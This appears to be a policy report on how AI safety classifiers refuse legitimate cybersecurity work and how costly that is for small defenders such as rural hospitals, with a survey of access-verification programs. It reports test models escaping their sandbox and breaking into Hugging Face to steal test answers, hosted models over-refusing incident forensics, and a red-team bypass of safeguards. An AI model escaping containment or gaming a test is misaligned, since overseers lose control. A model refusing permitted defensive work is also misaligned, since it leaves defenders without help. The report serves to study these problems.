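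Opus 5 still caught almost as many harmful requests as Fable 5. In one outside test, the security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's safeguards and completed one harmful task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. At least some of Fable 5's blocks on defensive work therefore seem to have added little protection. Anthropic replies that a stronger model justifies more caution. In a test of writing Firefox exploits, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%, so a harmful request that gets past Fable 5's classifiers could do more damage. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 for the same reason.

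Anthropic also changed what the classifiers are supposed to block. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let any user look for flaws in source code. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source. The change mainly helps organizations that write their own software, since customers usually receive software in compiled form. A hospital typically has only the compiled version of its imaging software, so a consultant it hires to examine that software would still be blocked.

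These comparisons also use a narrower definition of error than Campbell and colleagues did. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". A penetration tester who asks for an exploit is doing legitimate work, but Anthropic intends to block that request for ordinary users, so the block does not count as a false positive. The false-positive rate could fall to zero even if the classifier still blocked every penetration tester without special access. Samples of past sessions also leave out people who had stopped asking because they expected a refusal.

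Better models do not necessarily refuse fewer legitimate requests. In tests of security tasks in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate requests more often. The effect of claiming authorization may also have changed since 2024. Anthropic lists as a weakness of Mythos 5.1 that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

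### Judging a request by its content

Campbell and colleagues want models to analyze the user's intent and to treat authorization as a signal from the system, separate from the prompt's text. Linder and colleagues would instead base the decision on a request's technical content, which they rate on five properties. Security experts developed these properties by ignoring any stated purpose and comparing requests that looked similar but seemed to deserve different answers.

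Three leading models refused or carried out the same request depending on how it was introduced. The request was to use cloud credentials to collect files that may contain passwords, then wipe the activity logs. The table applies the five properties to this request.

| Property | What it measures | Rating of this request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful: it performs the main steps of stealing credentials |
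| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user is an attacker | Medium: the credentials could open many other systems |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer displays | Low to moderate: about one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited: useful in rare audits or investigations |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Low: defenders seldom search everything and then clear the logs |

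A developer uses the ratings to estimate an answer's value to attackers and to defenders. The value to attackers depends on how much the answer raises the chance that an attack succeeds and how much harm the attack would do. The contribution and complexity ratings indicate the rise in the chance of success, since help with a simple step that the attacker could do alone adds little. The value to defenders depends on how much one answer helps a legitimate user and how many such users would want it.

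A developer then sets a rule for which requests to allow. The strictest rule in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The credentials request fails with either introduction because its risk is medium. If the user asked only for a list of files that might contain exposed passwords, the risk would be lower and the benefit greater, so the request might pass. A user's claim of authorization would not affect either decision.

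The framework can also distinguish between requests that existing classifications treat as the same. Linder and colleagues compare a question about making a script run at every Windows login with one about making software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts. Three standard descriptions of attacks put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky, simpler and more common among legitimate users. But they rated the defensive benefit of both as negligible, so the strictest policy would refuse both, even though administrators ask the Windows question quite often.

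The ratings depend heavily on who assigns them. The experts disagreed, for example, about how much experience someone needs to extract data from the file where Windows stores a network's passwords. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings "highly subjective" and would prefer to base them on collected data. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account of the framework, describes it as a synthesis of expert judgment, not an objective measurement. A developer would also need an automatic way to rate requests, and attackers could still split an attack into pieces that look harmless.

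The frequency property could be a problem for weak defenders. Linder and colleagues reason that refusing an uncommon request inconveniences fewer people, and that rarity is weak evidence of bad intent. But a hospital's request during an intrusion is also uncommon, and it may be the most valuable one the hospital makes all year. A policy could allow for this by giving more weight to defensive benefit. The complexity property partly favors small organizations, because an expert-level answer is most useful to defenders without experts, though it is also most useful to unskilled attackers.

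### Measuring refusals by type of organization

None of these measurements breaks refusals down by the size or type of the requesting organization, so they cannot show whether a rural hospital gets more refusals than a bank. Either result is plausible. Professionals use more attack vocabulary and ask for more advanced help, which should raise their refusal rate, but they also know how to rephrase. A help desk worker may ask in everyday language, which a model is likely to answer, or may paste in an entire malicious script without explanation, which it may refuse.

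A study of refusal rates would first need to record, for each request, the organization's sector, its number of security staff and whether an outside firm made the request on its behalf. It should include requests made through security products. Security practitioners would have to judge each request's legitimacy without knowing how the model responded. The study should count refusals, fallbacks to a weaker model and vague answers separately, because they hinder the defender to different degrees.

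Researchers could use matched prompts, like those in RefusalBench, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the task. They could take one real problem, such as a suspicious script on a hospital server, and write the request twice, once as an experienced analyst would and once as a help desk worker would. If a model answered both versions, they could test it on harmful requests to see whether it was judging well or was simply permissive.

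Researchers would also need about 550 requests from each kind of organization to distinguish a refusal rate of 12% from one of 18% with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level. If each small hospital sent five relevant requests a year, collecting that many would take about 110 hospitals and a full year. Requests from the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so even more would be needed.

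Even if models refused every group of defenders at the same rate, the refusals could still harm some groups more than others. To measure that, researchers would have to record whether each person rephrased the refused request, used another tool, called an outside firm or gave up. AI companies are in the best position to begin, because they can see the refused requests and what the user tries next. Anthropic already samples security sessions using a privacy-protecting method, and it could group them by type of customer where it knows who the customer is.

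## What it costs to get work done after a refusal

After a refusal, a defender can reword the request, do the work by hand, hire a specialist, apply for an access tier, or run an open-weight model on owned or rented hardware. Hugging Face ran an open-weight model in July 2026, and its published accounts show most clearly what such a workaround involves.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruder came from a test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could exploit software flaws (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block such work. The test environment had no direct internet access, but GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied the environment with software. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke into its servers to get them. In a later technical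 report, OpenAI called these actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test.

The models entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut off their access on July 13, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They got in with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software, then collected credentials and moved through the internal network. Because of a configuration error, one stolen credential gave them administrator rights on several groups of servers, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the forensic report. The models read five datasets of test answers and an internal database. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, datasets or software.

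Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools had raised alerts, but its systems ranked them too low. The company lists among its repairs a change that gets a serious alert to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts did not reliably reach responders that quickly on that weekend. The Stack puts Hugging Face's annual recurring revenue at $100 million, so companies with substantial revenue can have gaps in weekend cover, as rural hospitals do.

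To learn what the intruder had done, the responders first gave the log of more than 17,000 events to hosted models. Hugging Face's forensic report of July 27 identified these as Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes the company's complaint that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". In its first disclosure, Hugging Face had made the stronger claim that using hosted models "did not work". Neither the report nor the disclosure gives the number of refusals or how many came from each model.

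Many of these blocks were probably false positives, because Anthropic intends to allow this kind of work. The timing was also unlucky, because Anthropic had re-released Fable 5 with stronger cybersecurity safeguards on June 30, less than two weeks before Hugging Face needed the model.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and ran a compressed version on its own servers. Because the intruder had encoded its messages, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets it had stolen. With GLM-5.2, the team worked out the encoding and recovered about four times as many. A defender without this help could have suffered more than a delay, because a company that does not know a password has been stolen may leave it in use.

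Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Running GLM-5.2 in-house had also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the providers.

### The length of the delay, and access programs

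Cisco Talos says the switch caused a delay, but nobody has published how long it lasted. Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on Thursday, July 16, and had detected it that same week. It reported then that the log analysis had taken hours, so the failed attempts, the switch and the main analysis must all have fit into about three days. The refusals probably did not give the intruder more time inside, because the full log existed only after the company had cut off access.

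It remains unclear whether Hugging Face belonged to Anthropic's verification program, and the company's first disclosure does not mention it. Membership might not have helped much, since the program, according to PromptArmor, covered Opus and Sonnet models at the time but not Fable 5. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program only after the intrusion.

A second case involved no emergency. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes how his team asked for a security review of its own open-source project. The team tried Anthropic's coding tool with Fable 5 and OpenAI's with GPT-5.6 Sol. One stopped early and the other tried to pass the job to a less capable model, so this team switched models too. Both teams already knew a good deal about AI.

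### The price of each option

The table estimates what each option would cost an organization with a log like Hugging Face's.

| Option | Time | Money | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | Minutes per attempt | Almost nothing | Some knowledge of the subject |
| Work by hand | About 293 hours of labor | About $17,600 in wages | Forensics and malware analysis |
| Hire specialists | Time to find them, then perhaps a week | About $32,000 for two people | Enough to choose and brief a firm |
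| Apply for an access tier | Depends on the developer's review | Mostly staff time | Enough to document the work |
| Rent hardware for an open-weight model | Hours, if capacity is free | About $770 a day | Running a large model |
| Buy a server for one | Often months | About $300,000 | Running and maintaining a large model |

These prices are rough assumptions. The estimate for manual work allows one minute for each of 17,600 actions and $60 an hour in wages. The others assume $400 an hour for a specialist working a 40-hour week, $4 an hour for each of eight rented chips, and $300,000 for a server with eight chips. The manual estimate seems about right. Ten analysts splitting the resulting 293 hours would finish in roughly four working days, and Hugging Face said that such an analysis usually takes days. Good analysts would save time by writing scripts but would spend far more than a minute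 on the difficult parts.

Rewording a prompt takes little effort but often fails, as it did for many of the refused prompts from the college competition. It helps least when the evidence itself triggers the block, because a responder cannot remove the attacker's commands from a log of the attack. Repeated attempts may also look suspicious. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that a responder cannot risk having an account flagged during an incident. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his concern is reasonable, since a defender whose account is flagged could lose the help the model was still providing.

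Analysis by hand is likely to become harder as more intruders use AI. Most of the 17,600 actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but the responders still had to separate them from the ones that worked. An AI agent can produce failed attempts almost for free, and each one gives defenders more to read.

Having to apply for access is tolerable for someone exploring a new feature, but not for someone with an intruder in the network. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes an example of the first case. In April 2026, a question about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, was blocked, and the error message pointed to the application form for Anthropic's verification program.

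Hosted models also have a drawback that an access tier does not remove. PromptArmor notes that customers can use Fable 5 only if they let Anthropic log their interactions and have people review them. Incident data often contain passwords and customer records, so many organizations could not accept this condition even if the model answered every question.

Open-weight models avoid this problem but need a lot of hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At four bits each, the parameters alone take up about 372 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold in memory. Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips, says the official instructions for running the model specify eight Nvidia H200 chips. The license is free, so nearly all the cost is in the equipment and the people who run it.

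Renting is much cheaper for an occasional emergency. At the assumed prices, a defender could rent eight chips for more than a year before spending as much as the server costs. But Cisco Talos warns that dedicated capacity without the provider's filters is often scarce, and that shared capacity can put the defender behind the same filters again. A defender who has not tested the arrangement may discover this during an attack.

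### Talos's "safety penalty"

In August 2026, Talos gave the name "safety penalty" to the friction that arises when safeguards built to protect the general public get in the way of legitimate security work.

Most security teams cannot afford to build and run leading models, so they rent them. Developers tighten the safeguards as the models get better at cyber tasks. Talos thinks that accepting these limits was reasonable while hosted models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning. In its view, defenders therefore face more refusals for less of an advantage, while attackers can choose a model that does not refuse. Talos concludes that organizations need "operational sovereignty", or the final say over what their AI may do. They would still have safeguards, but would set the rules themselves.

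The Hugging Face case supports the claim that the gap is narrowing. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were a step behind the newest hosted models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job. But Talos overstates its case when it says that every refusal during a live incident "multiplies by zero". Hugging Face lost three days at most, and the hosted models did part of the work. Talos's owner, Cisco, sells security products and data center equipment, so it could profit if more companies ran their own AI.

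David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further than Talos and wrote that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". That is true only if attackers would gain nothing from looser American models, and one blocked log analysis is no evidence either way.

Talos advises organizations to start by measuring their refusal rate. This makes sense for a security center that sends thousands of requests a month, but a small hospital sends too few to learn much from the rate.

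The remedies are also easier for large organizations to afford, because the main cost is fixed. A $300,000 server costs $6 per user at a bank with 50,000 computer users and $1,500 per user at a hospital with 200. Talos suggests a cheaper arrangement in which software detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller model that the organization controls. This reduces hardware spending, but someone still has to maintain two systems and check that both interpret requests the same way. If there is a safety penalty, it is probably largest for organizations that cannot afford any of Talos's remedies.

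### A small hospital with the same log

Suppose a 25-bed hospital with two IT staff found a similar intruder, and a hosted model refused to read the log. Reading it by hand would take both of them nearly four weeks if they did nothing else. They would probably also miss the encoded messages, and therefore most of the stolen passwords.

The hospital could afford to rent hardware, since a day's rental costs about as much as two hours of a specialist's time. But it would have nobody who could set up a large model and direct it through a forensic analysis. Its logs might also contain patients' names, and US health privacy law generally requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles such data for it. Signing one during an emergency could take longer than the analysis.

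A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure raised the same worry and asked whether a much smaller model would be "enough" for people without expensive servers. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers. This is plausible, because the four have 512 gigabytes of memory between them. At their 2025 launch price of about $4,000 each, they would cost about $16,000. They would be much slower than a server, and nobody in the exchange reported trying this setup on a real intrusion. The same money would cover around half of the urgent repairs that Burchfield and colleagues recommend for a rural hospital, and those repairs would protect the hospital every day.

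The hospital's most realistic choice would be to disconnect the affected machines and call an outside firm, perhaps one its insurer has already approved. The firm might get the same refusals, but it could have prepared a model in advance and spread the cost over many clients. The hospital would pay the fee and wait for the firm's staff to become available.

A hospital could also skip most of the analysis, rebuild every machine that might be affected and replace every password. Hugging Face did some of this as a precaution. A hospital that rebuilds without knowing how the intruder got in may leave the same route open, and it has to keep more systems offline for longer while patients need them. A refusal could therefore lengthen a hospital's downtime even if the staff never looked for a substitute for the model.

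### Proposed limits on Chinese models

Defenders who rely on GLM-5.2 or similar models may have to replace them. In November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including one to bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The US government counts healthcare as critical infrastructure, so the proposal could affect hospitals and the firms that protect them, depending on which functions lawmakers consider sensitive.

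The recommendations are not law, but restrictions have already begun. In its press release *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the House Select Committee on China welcomed an October order that bans DeepSeek's technology from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies named Z.ai among companies that had extracted capabilities from American models by questioning them on a huge scale. Neither the order nor the listing forbids an American hospital to download GLM-5.2.

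China could also cut off the supply. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. GLM-5.2's permissive license would let defenders keep using copies they had already downloaded, but they might not get the next version.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. This matters most when a model writes software or acts on live systems. The risk seems smaller when a model reads a log, especially on an isolated machine where people check the results. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

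The chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning for small hospitals, which may also choose whatever is cheapest, but it applies less to a model that a defender keeps for emergencies. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, whereas a hospital or its security firm could load a different model onto the same hardware and would mainly need to repeat the testing.

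Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, objects that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had failed it. This overlooks open-weight models from other countries and from American companies. Hugging Face's first disclosure does not mention trying one, so the case shows that GLM-5.2 worked but not that a Chinese model was necessary. Sherman argues more convincingly that policymakers should test whether American models are useful for defense before restricting the alternatives.

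### Possible replacements

Several companies outside China, including Nvidia, Meta and the French company Mistral, publish open-weight models that a defender could test as a replacement. The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* covers Nvidia's entry into the field. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, is small enough to run on a single data center chip, so it would be much cheaper to host than GLM-5.2.

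These models may do worse on hard cases. Moolenaar and Garbarino found that no American developer had yet matched the price, performance and flexibility of the Chinese models. They also note that a US standards agency rated Z.ai's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. But a hospital that wants to know what a script does may not need the most capable model.

A defender also cannot assume that an open-weight model will answer. Running it in-house avoids the developer's classifiers, but not any refusals trained into the model. Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B refused some of the students' requests in the college competition. The only way to find out whether a model will refuse is to test it on realistic attack logs beforehand, and an organization below the security poverty line is unlikely to have time to do that for each candidate.

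### A model shared by an industry group

Talos's most speculative proposal would let small organizations share this work. Industry groups that already exchange warnings about attacks could also jointly fund and govern a model, which Talos calls "collective inference". If 100 small hospitals split the price of a $300,000 server, each would pay $3,000, plus a share of the salaries of the people who run it. The group could test the model once for everyone and negotiate the privacy contracts in advance.

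Sharing works because most hospitals will not have an emergency on the same day. Talos acknowledges the exception, an attack on the whole sector, when every member would need the model at once. Members would also have to agree on whom to trust and what to block, as AI companies do now. Otherwise, an intruder who stole one hospital's login might gain access to a model with few restrictions. The group would have the advantage of knowing its members, and could phone a hospital whose requests looked strange.

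A shared model for hospitals would probably count as a sensitive function under the proposed ban, so the group would be wise to choose a non-Chinese one. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation into whether US policy spares American organizations a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairs want a national effort to build American open-weight models. If that effort succeeded, a hospital group could download a model for free and pay only for hardware and staff.

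## Who can pass the checks for less restricted models

A defender who cannot run an open-weight model can ask a developer to loosen the restrictions on a hosted one. OpenAI and Anthropic both have verification programs for this purpose. OpenAI let individuals apply from the start, while Anthropic gave its strongest model to a short list of organizations it chose.

### How the programs developed

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a limited set of organizations received more permissive models. In April OpenAI said it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. In August the company reorganized the program as Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers ordinary defensive work,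 and Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development. A stronger specialized model followed on November 5, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and Red members need separate approval to use it.

Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. Its Cyber Verification Program, which ran at the same time, loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) describes this as a merger of the two programs. On October 8, Anthropic launched a separate program, with on-site engineers, for people who defend the control systems of power grids, water systems and transport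 (Anthropic, 2026).

These changes opened the Mythos models to many more people. In April only Glasswing members had access. By October an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport could apply to use a newer version, though under tighter safeguards than a penetration testing firm would face.

### How Anthropic chose Glasswing's members

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members by how much damage an attack on their software could do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the first group included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google.

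In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from sectors mostly missing from the first group, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Many were vendors whose software other organizations rely on. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

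No small hospital, community bank or rural water utility could meet this criterion on its own, because none serves anywhere near 100 million people. Anthropic had a good reason for it, since a software company can repair a flaw once for all its customers, while a hospital that found the same flaw could usually only report it. But the criterion doesn't help with weaknesses that exist at only one organization, such as an account with excessive permissions. Rural hospitals have many of these, though a restricted model can already help with most of them.

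OpenAI criticized this kind of selection when it announced its expansion in April. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Matin was promoting a rival program, and the first members OpenAI named two days later looked much like Glasswing's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 of them. Eight are large banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and most of the others sell security or computing products. None is a hospital, utility or community bank. But the list covers only early members, and individuals could already apply.

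The number of places was also small compared with the need. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 needed them, Glasswing at its June size would have reached one in a thousand.

Organizations outside the United States have a further reason to object, because American companies, and to some extent American officials, decide who gets access. In August Anthropic said it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, and it now works with the government to review every application for its highest tier. A European grid operator that wanted to test its own control systems with the fewest restrictions would therefore have to satisfy another country's government. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and says it cannot approve people in the excluded ones.

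### What each tier requires

Anthropic's tiers differ most in what they require of the applicant's own security and past work. Some requirements concern API keys, which are long passwords that let a program use a model without a person signing in. The table summarizes Anthropic's published conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized high-risk testing of systems such as power grids |
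| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plan | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Identity check | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie; organizations add a legal name, address and registration number | As for organizations in Defense Access | As for organizations in Defense Access |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; new API keys every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Red Team controls plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
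| Evidence of past work | A description of the work | Certifications, accreditations or test reports | Authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

OpenAI has two tiers, but individuals and organizations enter the lower one by different routes. The next table draws on OpenAI's guides for applicants and administrators, none of which gives a target waiting time.

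| | Blue, individual | Blue, organization | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches | The same | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development |
| Who may apply | Adults in supported regions | Businesses and governments | Businesses and governments |
| Plan | Eligible paid plan | Company workspace or API account | Company workspace or API account |
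| Identity check | Personal identity check | Business verification, then an internal review | The same, with separate approval |
| Security controls | Advanced Account Security and a physical security key | Administrator turns access on for chosen users or projects | Single sign-on; approved internet addresses for API use of GPT-6 Cyber |
| Evidence of past work | May have to describe the work | May have to describe its capabilities and planned work | The same, under stricter review |

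The physical key is the most unusual condition for individuals. Advanced Account Security turns off password sign-in and email recovery, and a passkey stored on a phone does not meet the Daybreak requirement. OpenAI said the rule would start on September 1 and gave existing members until October 1 to comply. The cost is small, at $68 for two keys, which is less than half the usual price according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*.

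OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that asking for identification and a professional purpose will not prevent all misuse. A criminal can have a valid passport, but the checks make it harder for someone to return under a new name after OpenAI closes their account. The security controls make it harder to steal a member's access, which would otherwise be an attractive target.

### What the requirements ask of a hospital and a bank

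A 25-bed hospital with two IT staff could apply for Defense Access from a Team plan so that a model would help it during an intrusion. The account's owner would supply the hospital's registration details and a photo ID, describe the work and accept the terms. Once Anthropic approved the application, access would turn on automatically for everyone on the plan. A large bank would have more to do, because each of its Claude organizations needs its own application and an administrator must assign access by role or workspace, but it has staff for this work.

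The next table estimates how much each requirement would ask of the two.

| Requirement | Hospital with two IT staff | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Business verification | An afternoon of paperwork | Several applications |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Passkeys or security keys for two people | Probably in place already |
| No long-lived API keys | Nothing, if staff only use the chat application | Changes to every program that uses the model |
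| Data retention | A legal check on patient data | Perhaps an existing exemption |
| Company devices, network controls, background checks | Weeks of new work | Mostly existing policy |
| Proof of a security program | Perhaps the security rules for its sector | Annual report, certificate or bug bounty program |
| An experienced testing team | None | Certifications or published research |

Defense Access requires only the checks in the first four rows, and the hospital could probably pass all of them. The last three rows apply to Red Team Access, which the bank could get but the hospital almost certainly could not.

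Multi-factor authentication could still be a problem, depending on how Anthropic interprets its rule. An applicant must attest that the organization has this control "in place". If that means on every system in the building, many hospitals could not truthfully attest to it, because some of their old equipment does not support it. If it means only on the accounts that use Claude, two people can meet the rule in a few minutes. The narrower reading seems more likely, because Anthropic's instructions on adding users to the higher tiers require each added person to meet the security requirements.

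The rules for Defense Access become stricter on December 15, 2026. Members will need phishing-resistant authentication, such as a passkey or physical key, which works only on the genuine site. Codes sent by text message will not qualify, because attackers can capture a code through a fake login page and use it immediately. Anthropic will also stop accepting static or long-lived API keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a system the organization already runs and receives a short-lived credential.

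A hospital whose staff only use the chat application has no API keys to replace. But a hospital that has connected the model to its monitoring software, perhaps with a contractor's help, will need someone who understands identity systems. Until the deadline, it can instead replace its keys every week, which takes almost nine hours a year at ten minutes each time and is easy to forget during a holiday. The bank has far more programs to change, but its engineers have probably made similar changes for other services.

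Data retention is the condition most likely to stop a hospital that has passed every check. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models may use the program without retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. Both arrangements suit a bank with a large contract and its own cloud engineers. A hospital's logs may contain patients' names, so the hospital would have to establish that it can legally share them, or remove them, before asking for help.

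The user limits are one of the few conditions that could hinder the bank more than the hospital, which will never exceed them. Red Team Access allows 75 people, and Anthropic counts every account administrator toward that number. If the bank goes over, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

### The route for smaller testing firms

Anthropic tells hospitals and other organizations that hire outside penetration testers that the testing firm should apply for access, rather than the client. A hospital's tests therefore depend on whether its testers qualify for Red Team Access.

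An established firm needs only one credential in its own name. It can show that it assigns ID numbers in the CVE catalog, the public list of known software flaws, or that it was recently credited there with finding a flaw. Full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or a recognized testing accreditation also qualifies.

A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, it has public information about its testing services, and it has at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Most working firms could produce the documents easily. The two-tester requirement is harder to meet because it excludes consultants who work alone, and one of them may be all that a rural clinic can afford.

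Someone who works alone could try to qualify as an established firm by finding and reporting a flaw, then having their business credited for it. That takes skill but no staff or accreditation fee. The firm would still need the other Red Team controls, including background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic.

Approval for the tier covers only the firm's own systems. To test a client's systems, the firm needs a second approval, which it can apply for once it has a tier. The two reviews would take about three weeks if Anthropic met its target times, but reviews for Red Team Access are currently running late.

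### OpenAI's newest models

The benefit of a tier also depends on which models it covers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what trusted access changed in May. In its example, a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites, to confirm that a fix worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered ways to detect the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused when the user then asked it to run the exploit against a live website. Given the same request, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and reported a successful test on the local, vulnerable server.

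This middle level would be useful to a hospital with an old web server. Its staff, or a firm they hired, could test a copy of the server instead of the live one, which would be safer anyway.

Daybreak Blue provides this level of access on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, refuse less only for members of Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. An individual defender who passes OpenAI's checks for Blue therefore still faces the same restrictions as before on the newest models.

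OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra suggests that access may improve slowly. An earlier version of its guide told Blue members that OpenAI was working to give them reduced refusals on Astra. Under the newer version, they get reduced refusals only if their organization also has Red approval. A large company with both approvals can now let its ordinary security staff use Astra with fewer refusals, but a hospital with only Blue approval still can't.

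OpenAI has reason to be careful with these models. Axios reported in August that the company delayed Astra's release after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety testing. GPT-6 Sol is also probably good enough to explain a suspicious script or read a log. The restriction would matter more if attackers' tools improved and OpenAI kept reserving each new generation for Red. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 even in its lowest tier, though with the safeguards set for defensive work.

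### Approval to work for clients

Small organizations often leave their security to a managed security provider, so the provider's access matters more to them than their own. Both companies treat work for clients separately from work on an organization's own systems.

Anthropic uses the term "external use" for a provider using the model to serve customers. The provider first joins the Cyber Verification Program, then registers each service it wants to offer. In an approved managed service, the provider's staff use the model and review the results. The customer receives only the finished work and may not query the model or see its raw answers. The provider names a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A provider that serves customers without this approval can lose its membership in the program.

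Anthropic accepts applications for defensive security products whose customers cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own requests. A hospital could receive a list of suggested repairs from the first kind of product, but could not ask it a follow-up question about a strange file.

A provider on an Enterprise plan or the API can keep approved internal work separate from customer work. A Team plan gives everyone the same access, so Anthropic tells providers not to serve customers from a Team plan with program access until it has approved the service. A five-person IT company that looks after a dozen clinics could easily break this rule without realizing it.

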